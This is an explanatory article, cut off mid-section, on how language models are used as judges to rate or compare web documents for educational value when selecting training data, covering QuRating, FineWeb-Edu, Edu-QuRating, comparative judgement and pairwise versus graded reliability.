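# How language models compare documents for educational value, and how far human raters agree

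## Why language models are asked to judge educational value

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. It learns to do this from enormous amounts of text, most of it from the public web, and the developers' choice of text strongly affects the resulting model. Since 2023, several groups have used another language model to help choose the text. They ask it how educational a document is, or which of two documents has more educational value. A model used this way is usually called a judge.

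### What is wrong with raw web text

Common Crawl, a public archive, has collected snapshots of the web since 2007 and now holds petabytes of data. Much of this is menus, advertisements, lists of keywords, gibberish and copies of other pages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, note that such text can harm models trained on it, possibly because most uses of a model involve nothing like it. Removing too much text also harms models, because they need a great deal of it and usually train on it only once or a few times.

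Developers first clean web text with simple rules. FineWeb, the training set that Penedo and colleagues built at Hugging Face, leaves out any page on which 12% or fewer of the lines end in a punctuation mark. That rule alone removes about a tenth of the tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes, typically words or pieces of words. After all the rules and the removal of duplicates, 15 trillion tokens remain.

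Rules like these remove junk text, but they cannot distinguish a clear explanation of photosynthesis from a well-punctuated celebrity profile. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) also criticize two subtler filters. One keeps pages that resemble Wikipedia, a resemblance they consider an imprecise measure of quality. The other keeps text to which an existing language model assigns a high probability, which lets through pages that are merely simple and repetitive.

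### A large model labels a sample and a small one scores the rest

People could judge documents better than a punctuation rule can, but not hundreds of millions of them. Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) scored 322 million web documents in *Edu-QuRating*. At one minute per document, one person would need about 2,700 working years to judge them all. A large language model is much faster, but running one over every document in such a collection is still too slow and expensive, so the usual procedure has two stages.

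In *Large Language Model-guided Document Selection* (2024), the Apple researchers Kong, Gunter and Pang drew two million documents at random from a web collection of 878 billion tokens. They gave the middle 1,500 tokens of each to Llama-2-chat 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and asked whether the passage was educational and engaging for a college student. The model had to answer Yes or No. They then trained a much smaller model to predict those answers, ran it over the whole collection and kept roughly the top quarter.

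The large model is there because it follows the instruction more faithfully, the small one because it is cheap enough to run on everything. Something gets lost between them, and the loss is measurable. A small model with 85 million parameters reproduced the large model's labels with an F1 score of 0.78, and one with a billion parameters reached 0.84. (F1 combines the share of a filter's picks that are right with the share of the right documents that it picks; 1 is perfect.)

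A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text scored 35.5% on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%. A model trained on the same number of tokens from the whole collection scored 30.0%. But filtering may not help if the judge is weak. When Kong and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat as the judge instead, about 98% of its labels were Yes, and the model trained on its selection did slightly worse than one trained on the whole collection.

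### The basic terms

Before a language model outputs a token, it computes a logit for every token that could come next. A logit is a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. Exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials turns the logits into probabilities. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities.

Suppose that only three tokens were possible, "A", "B" and "The", with logits of 3, 2 and 0. Their probabilities would be 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The log-probability of "A" would be −0.35 and that of "B" −1.35, so the gap between the two is 1 on either scale. (Statisticians also use "logit" for the logarithm of p/(1−p). "Log-odds" is the less confusing name for that quantity.)

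A zero-shot label is a judgement that a model gives with no examples of correct answers in the prompt and no training on the task. The Yes and No answers from Llama-2-chat 70B are zero-shot labels. Kong and colleagues also put five labelled examples in the prompt of the 7-billion-parameter version, and the labels it gave with those examples were not zero-shot.

A pointwise rating is a grade for one document on its own, such as 4 out of 5 for a page that explains fractions. A pairwise judgement is a choice between two documents, such as choosing the page on fractions over a gossip column.

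### From code files to web pages

This work began with computer code. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) read samples of the Python files that models usually learn from. They found files that make no sense without other files, files that only set constants, and algorithms buried in badly documented functions. A human student would learn little from these, and the Microsoft researchers conjectured that the same is true of a language model.

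In "Textbooks Are All You Need", GPT-4 labelled a small sample of code files for their educational value to a beginner, which spared people a tedious job. A simple classifier extended the labels to the rest, so that files of low value could be filtered out. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, a small model trained on unfiltered files levelled off at 12.19%. The same kind of model trained on the filtered files reached 17.68% in well under half the training steps. The filtered code was used to train phi-1, which outperformed many much larger models at writing short Python functions.

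Wettig and colleagues worked with general text and used pairwise judgements instead of pointwise ratings. Of the four criteria they tried, which included writing style and density of facts, educational value made the best filter. A model trained on text chosen for educational value performed about as well as one trained for 50% more steps on randomly chosen text. They had no access to the logits of their judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, so they sampled its answer 20 times and used the share of answers that chose each text as a measure of confidence.

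Penedo and colleagues went back to pointwise ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5. Pages with a predicted grade of at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, which keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. They chose the threshold of 3 as a compromise between performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning, which educational text helps most, and performance on other tests such as HellaSwag, which is about everyday situations.

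*Edu-QuRating*, which the organisation Fab AI published in September 2026, starts from a version of FineWeb-Edu with further duplicates removed. Nearly all the text in that dataset is already educational, so Garrod and colleagues ask about particular qualities, such as factual accuracy or the order in which a text presents its material. They also replaced repeated sampling with a single pass through the judge, from which they take the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". In a trial on 500 samples, this method used a twentieth of the calls, and its results differed from the repeated-sampling estimates by less than 0.03 on average.

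The benefit for training was modest this time. The average score across nine benchmarks was 39.0%, against 38.1% for plain FineWeb-Edu, with a single training run for each. The earlier filter had presumably already produced some of the easy gains.

| Work | Judge | Kind of label | Sample for the judge | Text for the small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunasekar and colleagues | GPT-4 | pointwise | about 100,000 code files | over 35 million code files |
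| Wettig and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | pairwise | 250,000 pairs | 260 billion tokens |
| Kong and colleagues | Llama-2-chat 70B | pointwise, Yes or No | 2 million documents | 878 billion tokens |
| Penedo and colleagues | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | pointwise, 0 to 5 | 460,000 pages | 15 trillion tokens |
| Garrod and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | pairwise | 200,000 pairs | 322 million documents |

### Comparative judgement by people

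Researchers asked people to choose between two texts long before language models existed. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that someone who repeatedly compares the same two specimens of handwriting will not always prefer the same one. He used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the specimens are on a scale of excellence. They are far apart if the first wins 99 comparisons in 100, and close together if it wins 55.

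To get actual distances, Thurstone defined the scale so that a person's varying impressions of any one specimen form a bell curve. In the simplest version, where the impressions of every specimen vary equally widely, the distance is

$$S_1 - S_2 = 1.4142\,x_{12},$$

where $x_{12}$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the share of wins. A specimen that wins 76% of the time has $x_{12} \approx 0.71$ and so stands one unit above its rival. The judge must always choose, since the method allows no verdict of "equal". Thurstone discussed its use for handwriting, children's drawings and English composition.

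*Comparative Judgement* (2023), by the policy team at the English exam board AQA, uses height to explain the appeal of comparing things in pairs. People are bad at guessing a stranger's height, but they can almost always tell which of two people is taller.

Examiners can mark essays by comparing them in pairs. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026), 15 experienced examiners each judged 100 pairs of essays from the GCSE English exam, which pupils in England usually take at 16. They were asked to choose the better essay overall and were allowed to go by gut reaction. Each of the 150 essays was judged about 20 times, and a statistical model converted the wins and losses into marks.

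Earlier studies of the method tend to report very high reliabilities, above 0.8 and even 0.9. Reliability here means the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences between essays. The drawback is that making 20 quick judgements per essay may take longer than marking it carefully once.

It is also unclear how much comparison itself improves on ordinary marking. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, suggest that the number of judgements behind each mark can explain any advantage. This matters for language models because repeated answers from one model all carry the same leanings, so averaging them does not cancel those leanings out as it does with a panel of examiners.

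### From wins to scores

The calculation that *QuRating* and *Edu-QuRating* use is a close relative of Thurstone's. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. Each item $i$ has a score $s_i$, and the chance that it beats item $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one document scores 2.5 and another scores 1.5, the difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that the first document will win about 73% of comparisons. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The scale has no natural zero, so adding 10 to every score would leave the differences and these probabilities unchanged.

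In practice, the scores are unknown and have to be calculated from the wins. If one document beats another 73 times in 100, the best-fitting difference between their scores is about 1, and with enough overlapping pairs every document gets a place on one scale. Both projects also train a small model to produce the score from the text, so that documents no judge has compared can be scored too.

When a judge compares two documents and gives one a probability of 0.73, that number may depend partly on how the prompt presents the texts. Wettig and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5-turbo to disregard the order of the texts, but the order still affected its choices. The discussion so far has assumed that the number depends only on the texts themselves.

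Even if the preference is real, the benchmark gains don't show whether people share it, because a filter can improve a model's exam results when a teacher would have picked different pages.

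## What "educational value" means in a prompt

A teacher and a judge may pick different pages because they define "educational" differently. The early projects defined the term for different students, from beginning coders to college students. The definitions behind QuRating, FineWeb-Edu and Edu-QuRating also differ in other ways, including whether the text has to be true.

### Three definitions

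Wettig and colleagues define the criterion in one sentence, telling the judge to choose the text that "has more educational value", for example because "it includes clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, or questions and answers". They don't specify a student, age or subject. They also tell the judge to ignore the language and length of the texts, and to choose one even if the two seem about equally good.

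They picked these examples because they thought such text would be especially good for teaching a language model to reason. Their other three criteria each have a separate prompt. The judge chooses the text that "has a more polished and beautiful writing style", the one that "contains more facts and trivia" (obscure facts count for more than common knowledge), or the one that "requires greater expertise and prerequisite knowledge to understand it".

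The documents that Wettig and colleagues picked as clear cases help show what they meant by educational value. The high-value examples are lessons from Khan Academy, a free teaching website, science and history textbooks, and a few Wikipedia articles. The low-value examples are reality TV transcripts, gossip, fantasy and science fiction books, niche Wikipedia articles, and three obscure how-to articles from WikiHow. The how-to articles are a surprising choice, since they consist of step-by-step instructions. Evidently the subject mattered too, although the prompt doesn't mention it.

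For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues ask whether a page would be useful for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". They aimed this low because they did not want the judge to favour highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers on arXiv. A page starts at 0 and can earn five points:

- 1 point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements.
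- A second point for touching on matters relevant to education, even if the page is superficial, disorganised or a poor match for educational standards.
- A third for being fit for educational use and introducing key ideas from school curricula. The page may be incomplete, or too complex for grade-school pupils.
- A fourth for being highly useful at a level no higher than grade school, like a textbook chapter with exercises and solutions.
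- A fifth for being outstanding and perfectly suited to teaching at that level, with detailed reasoning, an easy style and no complex content.

The points work more like levels than a running total, since a page can't be both disorganised (the second point) and coherent (the third). Still, this prompt format worked best of those that Penedo and colleagues tried, and others have since reused it. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) keeps the prompt and adds only information about the language. A Hindi version in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) grades pages from 1 to 5 for how "informative and educational" they are. It also keeps the grade-school ceiling, which was originally a decision about arXiv abstracts in English.

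Garrod and colleagues split educational value into six dimensions. The judge compares two excerpts on one dimension at a time, without regard to the others.

| Dimension | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Overall educational level | prior knowledge and difficulty: abstraction, specialist terms, symbols |
| Primary suitability | fit for pupils aged about 5 to 11 |
| Secondary suitability | fit for pupils aged about 12 to 18 |
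| Factual accuracy | correctness, precision, consistency, no unsupported claims |
| Lesson engagement | relatable examples, interaction, an inviting tone, memorable images |
| Pedagogical structure | clear order, accessible language, fitting examples, little irrelevant detail |

They treat only accuracy, engagement and structure as measures of quality. The other dimensions describe the audience, and no level is better in itself, because a text teaches well only when its demands match what the learner already knows. They also wrote 14 narrower criteria for early reading, half for texts that children read and half for texts that guide teachers.

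### Learners, ages and models

"Educational value" can mean that a text is useful to some learner, that it suits a given age, or that it is good material for training a language model. A text can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others. A graduate student may learn a great deal from a topology textbook that would teach a nine-year-old nothing. A celebrity story in short, simple sentences suits the nine-year-old's reading level but teaches almost nothing.

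A text's value to a pupil can differ from its value for training a model. A second copy of a good lesson on fractions would help a pupil as much as the first, yet developers delete such copies before training. Few teachers would look for pages with fewer facts, but when Wettig and colleagues selected the text that their ratings placed lowest on facts and trivia, the resulting model did better on all three of their commonsense tests than one trained on randomly chosen text. The same happened with text that required little expertise.

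The value of a page as training text also depends on what else is in the collection. When Wettig and colleagues kept only the pages with the highest educational value, the model's perplexity was 10.59, against 8.96 for random selection. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. When they instead drew pages at random with better odds for the higher-rated ones, it was 8.91. The two selections by educational value did tie on the average of ten benchmark tasks. Still, a mediocre page on a rare subject may well be more useful to a model than another excellent page on photosynthesis, though not to someone who wants to learn about photosynthesis.

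### Four hard cases

The verdicts below are predictions from the wording. A real judge may have ideas of its own about what is educational.

**A correct but impenetrable graduate text** can earn the third point on the FineWeb-Edu scale, which allows concepts too complex for grade school, but not the fourth. A grade of 3 is just enough to pass the filter, so aiming the prompt at young pupils does not keep such texts out. Consistent with this, Penedo and colleagues report a lower (better) perplexity on arXiv papers for a model trained on FineWeb-Edu (23.4) than for one trained on plain FineWeb (32.3). QuRating's sentence could count for or against the text, because a dense proof is step-by-step reasoning but hardly a clear explanation. Edu-QuRating is the least favourable of the three. The text would score well on accuracy but badly on engagement and structure, and Garrod and colleagues keep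 only documents that score above the median on all three criteria.

Suppose a page uses simple steps and exercises to teach that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun, when the real cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis. Neither QuRating's sentence nor any of the five FineWeb-Edu points mentions truth, so this page could get top marks from both. Only Edu-QuRating has a criterion that counts against the page, and only if the judge notices the mistake. Garrod and colleagues include accuracy because a learner who absorbs an error ends up with a misconception, which can be harder to correct than a gap in knowledge.

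**A fairy tale for preschool children.** This text does badly under almost every prompt. It explains nothing, and QuRating's examples of low value included fantasy books. It introduces no key ideas from a curriculum, so it should not earn FineWeb-Edu's third point. A related Portuguese prompt, in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), is harsher and gives the lowest grade to any very simple or very short text. Under Edu-QuRating the tale would probably score well on engagement and badly on accuracy, because it describes impossible things such as talking wolves. When Garrod and colleagues scored a separate set of teaching materials, the accuracy scores of the preschool ones fell into two clusters, and they suspect that fantastical stories are the reason. Yet their criteria for early readers reward familiar words, rhyme and repetition, which are plentiful in many fairy tales. Simple stories can also make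 good training text. Garrod and colleagues list TinyStories, a collection of such stories, among the curated datasets that have made small models surprisingly capable.

**A forum answer with worked steps** closely fits QuRating's sentence, which mentions questions, answers and steps. FineWeb-Edu's prompt is less favorable unless schools teach the subject, and an answer about a leaking tap would be unlikely to earn the third point. The kind of forum also seems to matter. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised perplexity on Reddit from 23.8 to 29.9, but slightly lowered it on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, from 9.06 to 8.86. Conversational writing may score lower because of its form as well as its subject. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) reports that quality filters favor structured, knowledge-rich text over ordinary social media discussion, and *Is a Document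 Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that a Wikipedia-like style can raise an educational score. Edu-QuRating would reward the worked steps under structure, whatever the subject.

### How far the definitions diverge

Garrod and colleagues compared their six scores with the FineWeb-Edu score across their whole collection. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The correlations ran from 0.042 for lesson engagement to 0.326 for secondary suitability. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so even secondary suitability accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the FineWeb-Edu score. All six scores together account for about 23%, and the other five without secondary suitability account for 14%. It is a little odd that the FineWeb-Edu score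 is most closely related to suitability for teenagers, since its prompt is about grade school.

These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. The documents had all passed the FineWeb-Edu filter, which removed most of the pages that every definition would reject. This narrowed the range of scores, and a narrower range lowers correlations. The two projects also used different judges and different small models, so the definitions don't account for all of the disagreement.

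Scores for accuracy, engagement and structure are also only weakly related. The share of documents above the median on all three was 16.1%. It would be 12.5% (half of a half of a half) if the scores were unrelated and 50% if they were identical.

In QuRating the criteria overlap more. The judge's preferences on most pairs of criteria correlate at about 0.45 to 0.55, though writing style and required expertise correlate at only 0.29. Part of the reason may be that Wettig and colleagues drew their pairs of documents from a much broader collection. A page of spam will rank below a textbook on all four criteria, and enough pairs like that will make any sensible criteria look related.

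Difficulty seems to go with higher quality in one study and lower quality in another. In QuRating, the text that required more expertise also tended to win on educational value. Among the roughly 15,800 teaching materials that Garrod and colleagues scored separately, those at a higher educational level tended to be much less engaging.

### One score or several

A filter must either keep or drop each page, and a single score makes that easy. A single well-chosen criterion can also beat a mixture. The model that Wettig and colleagues trained on text chosen for educational value averaged 46.7% on their ten tasks, compared with 45.7% for one trained on a mixture of text chosen by all four criteria and 44.9% for one trained on randomly selected text. They suspect that writing style lowered the mixture's average, since it supplied a quarter of the text and barely beat random selection on its own.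 Each extra criterion also required another full round of comparisons, because GPT-3.5-turbo made worse judgments when asked about all four at once.

*RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a dataset of German academic web pages, combines seven properties into a weighted sum from 0 to 132. Educational value, content quality, signs of reasoning and freedom from commercial bias count double, while audience level does not count at all. The paper describes the score as a convenience ranking that has not been calibrated against human judgement. In any sum, strengths can make up for faults, so a lively, well-organised page may score well despite being wrong.

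Separate scores avoid this, because a developer can set a minimum for each. A publisher of books for six-year-olds and a developer training a model can also start from the same scores and keep different pages. In one run, Garrod and colleagues mistakenly set a higher minimum for structure and lower minimums for accuracy and engagement than they had intended. The resulting model averaged 39.6% on their benchmarks, against 39.0% with the intended rule, but with one training run each, that difference could be noise.

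Adding more scores brings diminishing returns, though. On the separate teaching materials, four combinations of the six scores captured 95% of the variation. Splitting educational value into several scores also doesn't settle what the phrase means. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) grades text on 11 dimensions. Its "educational value" dimension covers clear, structured explanations, and step-by-step reasoning is a separate dimension. QuRating counts both as educational value.

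One score is probably enough to separate lessons from spam, since nearly any definition of educational value would do that. The case for using several scores is much stronger when the remaining pages are all educational in some sense.

### What a correct label could mean

Two people who disagree about whether a topology textbook has more educational value than a lesson on fractions may both be right, because each may be thinking of a different reader.

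One could judge a label by whether it follows from the wording of the prompt. The wording is clear enough to compare a Khan Academy lesson with a gossip column, but QuRating's sentence doesn't make clear how to judge the topology textbook. One could instead go by what suitable people would choose, but teachers and parents fill gaps in the wording differently, and people disagree among themselves. For a developer, the best labels are the ones that produce the best model. A single label is neither right nor wrong by that standard, because the only way to test it is to train a model on text chosen using thousands of labels.

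A more specific question would have a right answer more often. "Which of these would better help a 12-year-old who has never heard of photosynthesis?" specifies a reader and a purpose, and adding "Treat factual errors as serious faults" would settle how to treat the misleading lesson about summer. Anyone who tests a judge against human raters should specify the same reader and purpose for both, because otherwise they may disagree only because they were answering different questions.

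## Comparing two documents instead of grading one

A developer can ask a language model to grade each document or to choose between two. Wettig and colleagues used comparisons for QuRating because GPT-3.5 seemed more reliable at comparing documents than at grading them. Most later studies agree that comparison is more reliable, but some find that it makes models rely more on superficial features.

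### One comparison, step by step

Wettig and colleagues insert each criterion in turn into the same template. For educational value, the prompt consists of:

1. An instruction to compare two text excerpts and choose the one with more educational value, with the examples quoted earlier.
2. The list of things to ignore (language, length and order).
3. A note that the texts are cut off, so the judge has to infer the context, followed by the instruction to choose even in close cases.
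4. The two excerpts, under the labels "Option A" and "Option B".
5. A request to answer with a single word, A or B.

If option A explains how plants turn light into sugar and option B describes an actor's divorce, the judge should output "A" and nothing else.

Wettig and colleagues chose this wording by trying variants on a few examples. They got better results when the system message (a standing instruction that comes before the prompt) only called the model a helpful assistant than when it called it an expert in every subject. The two excerpts in a pair always have the same number of tokens, so they did not rely on the instruction about length.

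A judge that answers in one word can't write out its reasoning first, but this may reduce its accuracy less than one would expect. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, gave four GPT models pairs of chatbot answers in which the worse answer looked better. All four chose correctly less often when they had to explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers first. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell from 86% to 83%. Those models are now old, and models trained to reason at length may behave differently.

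### Why the excerpts are short

In half of the pairs, both excerpts have 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 English words. In the other half, the length is random, between 256 and 512 tokens. Wettig and colleagues kept the excerpts this short because GPT-3.5-turbo struggled with pairs of long documents and chose by position instead. Newer judges may not need such short excerpts, but *MuRating* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) kept both the prompt and the lengths when using GPT-4o to judge 300,000 pairs.

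A fragment can misrepresent its document. A random piece of a biology textbook may be a clear account of cell division or part of the index. An article that presents a popular misconception and then corrects it will look wrong if the excerpt ends before the correction. The judge also can't tell from an excerpt whether a long text moves sensibly from easy ideas to hard ones, which is much of what a criterion like Edu-QuRating's pedagogical structure covers.

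None of this makes the label wrong for the excerpt itself, and the small model learns from that same excerpt. The trouble starts when scores for fragments stand in for a score of the whole. Wettig and colleagues rate a longer text by splitting it into segments of up to 512 tokens and averaging their ratings, weighted by length. Suppose a text of 1,200 tokens has segments of 512, 512 and 176 tokens with ratings of 2, 1 and −1. Its overall rating is

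$$\frac{512 \cdot 2 + 512 \cdot 1 + 176 \cdot (-1)}{1200} \approx 1.13.$$

Putting the segments in the wrong order would leave this number unchanged, although it could ruin the lesson.

### The case for pairs

A judge can decide which of two pages is better without using a scale. Giving a single page 4 out of 5 requires a fixed standard for what a 4 is, and the judge has to apply that standard equally to pages about fractions and pages about tax law.

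Comparing two documents also makes it easier to combine several raters. Chen and colleagues had four for English text, including the FineWeb-Edu classifier and GPT-4o with QuRating's prompt. The raters' scores were in different units, so Chen and colleagues used only which of two documents each rater preferred. If three of the four prefer document A, the preference for A is 0.75.

However, the developer needs a scale again when deciding what to keep, because comparisons only rank documents against one another. Even among a thousand pages of spam, one page will rank first. Chen and colleagues keep the top 10% of documents, which works for collecting a fixed amount of text but doesn't guarantee a minimum standard.

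Comparisons should also be less sensitive to changes in the judge's standards. If a judge grades Arabic text more harshly than English text, two Arabic documents both lose marks, but the better one should still win. To test this, Chen and colleagues translated 200 pairs of English texts into Arabic and another 200 into Spanish. They had GPT-4o grade each text from 1 to 10 and compare the two texts in each pair, repeating each judgement 20 times and averaging. The grades varied noticeably with the language, especially those between 3 and 6, while the preferences hardly changed.

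The test had no human labels, so it measured consistency rather than accuracy. Some of the stability is also unsurprising, because a clear preference stays near 0 or 1 in any language. Drift cancels only when it affects both documents equally, so a judge that undervalues forum posts will still undervalue them when comparing them with a textbook.

The remaining argument for comparisons is that they bring out fine differences. Two good lessons on fractions may both get a 4, whereas a comparison puts one ahead, though not necessarily the right one. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) normally has a judge grade documents from 1 to 5, but recommends comparisons for small, carefully selected datasets, where the grades bunch together.

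### How well comparisons do in tests

According to *Who can we trust?* (2026), recent work finds that pairwise judgements tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgement. The evidence in QuRating itself is limited. Wettig and colleagues ranked ten texts by writing style, from the opening of an F. Scott Fitzgerald novel down to a string of random characters. They compared their ranking with GPT-3.5's judgements using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau was 0.79 when GPT-3.5 compared texts in pairs and 0.61 when it graded each text from 1 to 10.

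Ten texts make 45 pairs, so without ties those figures correspond to about 40 and 36 pairs in the right order. A difference of four pairs is weak evidence, and equal grades may explain some of it, since they leave a pair unordered. Also, the criterion was writing style rather than educational value, and the researchers produced the reference ranking themselves.

Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) ran a much larger test in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*. They asked six open-weight models how hard the questions in two American medical licensing exams were. Each model rated every question once from 0 to 100, and also compared it with at least 40 others, in both orders. The true difficulty came from the results of real candidates. In 11 of 12 cases (six models on two exams), a model's comparisons gave a ranking closer to the true one than its ratings did. For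 the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, the Spearman correlation, which is calculated from rankings instead of raw scores, rose from 0.349 to 0.424 on one exam and from 0.411 to 0.439 on the other.

That test favored comparisons, because each model made 27,040 comparisons but only 667 ratings for the 667 questions of the first exam. With five comparisons per question, the best judge's comparisons still did better than its ratings on the first exam (0.384) but not on the second (0.402). Using a stronger judge may matter more than using comparisons, since a single rating per question from Claude Opus 5 did about as well as the best combination of comparisons and other signals from the open-weight models.

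The results also show that judges are least reliable on close pairs, the ones comparisons are supposed to help with. Gemma 4 31B got about 64% of all pairs right, and more than 80% of those with the largest gaps in difficulty.

*LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) tested comparisons on student essays from two collections, ASAP and TOEFL11. Shibata and Miyamura sampled 5,000 pairs, asked the judge for a reasoned verdict on each pair in both orders, and trained a small network to turn the verdicts into scores. They compared this method with plain grading and with a method that grades several traits separately and combines the results. The numbers below are quadratic weighted kappas, which measure how closely two sets of grades match and penalise large disagreements most. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement with the human graders, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

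| Essays | Judge | Plain grade | Trait grades | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | Mistral-7B | 0.429 | 0.511 | 0.617 |
| ASAP | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.315 | 0.346 | 0.635 |
| ASAP | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.670 |
| ASAP | GPT-4o-mini | 0.426 | 0.485 | 0.630 |
| ASAP | GPT-4o | 0.509 | 0.491 | 0.653 |
| TOEFL11 | Mistral-7B | 0.133 | 0.594 | 0.536 |
| TOEFL11 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.373 | 0.608 |
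| TOEFL11 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.021 | 0.356 | 0.633 |
| TOEFL11 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.122 | 0.533 | 0.658 |
| TOEFL11 | GPT-4o | 0.238 | 0.532 | 0.645 |

Comparing essays worked better than grading them one at a time in nine of the ten cases. The exception was Mistral-7B on TOEFL11, where reversing the order of the essays changed 51% of the model's judgments. Models trained on human-scored essays still do better, with the best reaching 0.792 on ASAP, against 0.670 for the best result from comparisons.

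Comparing essays accounts for only part of the large gains. The small network also receives a numerical summary of each essay's text, so it can apply what it learns about one essay to similar ones. Shibata and Miyamura then stretch the scores so that the weakest essay gets the lowest possible grade and the strongest gets the highest. A plain grader that ranks the essays well but grades every essay too harshly would get a low kappa, and rescaling its grades might fix much of that with little effort. Stretching can also produce wrong grades if the sample contains no very weak or very strong essays.

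These tests concern the difficulty of questions and the quality of student writing. Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about educational text. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on English text chosen by different raters and averaged the results of 12 benchmarks. The average was 49.5% with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which learned from grades, 48.3% with the QuRating method, which learns from comparisons, and 51.2% with their own combination of four raters. The raters differ in much more than the use of pairs. Chen and colleagues also kept only the top-scored text, which Wettig and colleagues had found to work badly with their own ratings. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that comparisons produce better training data.

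### When a comparison makes the judge more superficial

Jeong and colleagues compared the two methods on two sets of chatbot answers. One set, MT-Bench, contains ordinary answers, and the other contains 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other only looks good. When the judge gives separate grades, the answer with the higher grade counts as the judge's choice. The table shows the percentage of the judge's verdicts that matched the human ones.

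| Judge | Deceptive pairs, separate grades | Deceptive pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, separate grades | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52 | 36 | 52 | 61 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 78 | 55 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 68 | 62 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 86 | 52 | 69 |

Comparison made the judges more accurate on ordinary answers but less accurate on deceptive ones, where GPT-3.5-turbo did worse than chance. Jeong and colleagues suggest that presenting both answers together draws attention to their most visible differences, such as fluency. Yet in 64 of 100 wrong verdicts that came with an explanation, the explanation correctly described the weakness of the answer the judge preferred.

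This suggested a compromise, in which the judge analyses each answer separately and then compares the two using those analyses. On the deceptive pairs, it raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68% to 78%. On the ordinary pairs, scores stayed within about three points of those from plain comparison.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges. They had a model rewrite the losing answer in a pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, but not to improve it. The rewrite changed the verdict in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two answers, and in about 9% when they graded each answer separately. The large judges were no more resistant than the small ones.

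Part of the advantage of grades may come from their coarseness. On a scale from 1 to 7, a small shift in the judge's assessment often leaves the grade unchanged, whether the cause is a flattering tone or a real improvement. A judge comparing two documents can respond to finer differences, including irrelevant ones.

Few web pages imitate good lessons as carefully as the deceptive answers imitate good answers. But QuRating's prompt lists step-by-step reasoning and questions and answers as signs of educational value, and a page written to attract search traffic can have numbered steps and a list of questions while teaching almost nothing. A model comparing that page with a better but plainly written lesson could well choose the page.

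### Forced choices and ties

Judges seldom answer "tie" when they are allowed to, unlike in QuRating, which forces a choice. Tripathi and colleagues gave four judges this option for pairs of answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well, so a tie was the correct verdict. The judges declared a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3% of cases. When they graded the same answers separately, they gave identical grades to both answers in 85% to 93% of the pairs.

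A developer can also infer a tie when swapping the order of two documents produces conflicting verdicts. Shibata and Miyamura do this with essays, and also accept "tie" as an answer. Xiong and colleagues don't offer a tie option, and give each question half a win when the two verdicts conflict. Cui and colleagues also give each side half a win, but for a declared tie.

Forcing a choice does little harm if the developer tracks how consistent the answers are. If 11 of 20 answers favour text A, the result is effectively a tie. Wettig and colleagues trained their small model only on pairs where at least 75% of the answers, over both orders, chose the same text. For educational value, about 71% of all pairs met this threshold, but only 60% of pairs of arXiv papers did. The filter therefore removes most close pairs before training, although they are the main reason for preferring comparisons to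 grades.

### Cycles

Grades always put documents in an order, with some ties, but comparisons may not, because a judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Researchers call such preferences non-transitive.

A cycle doesn't require carelessness. Suppose a judge prefers whichever lesson is better in most respects, and three lessons rank as follows:

- For clarity, A is best, then B, then C.
- For depth, B is best, then C, then A.
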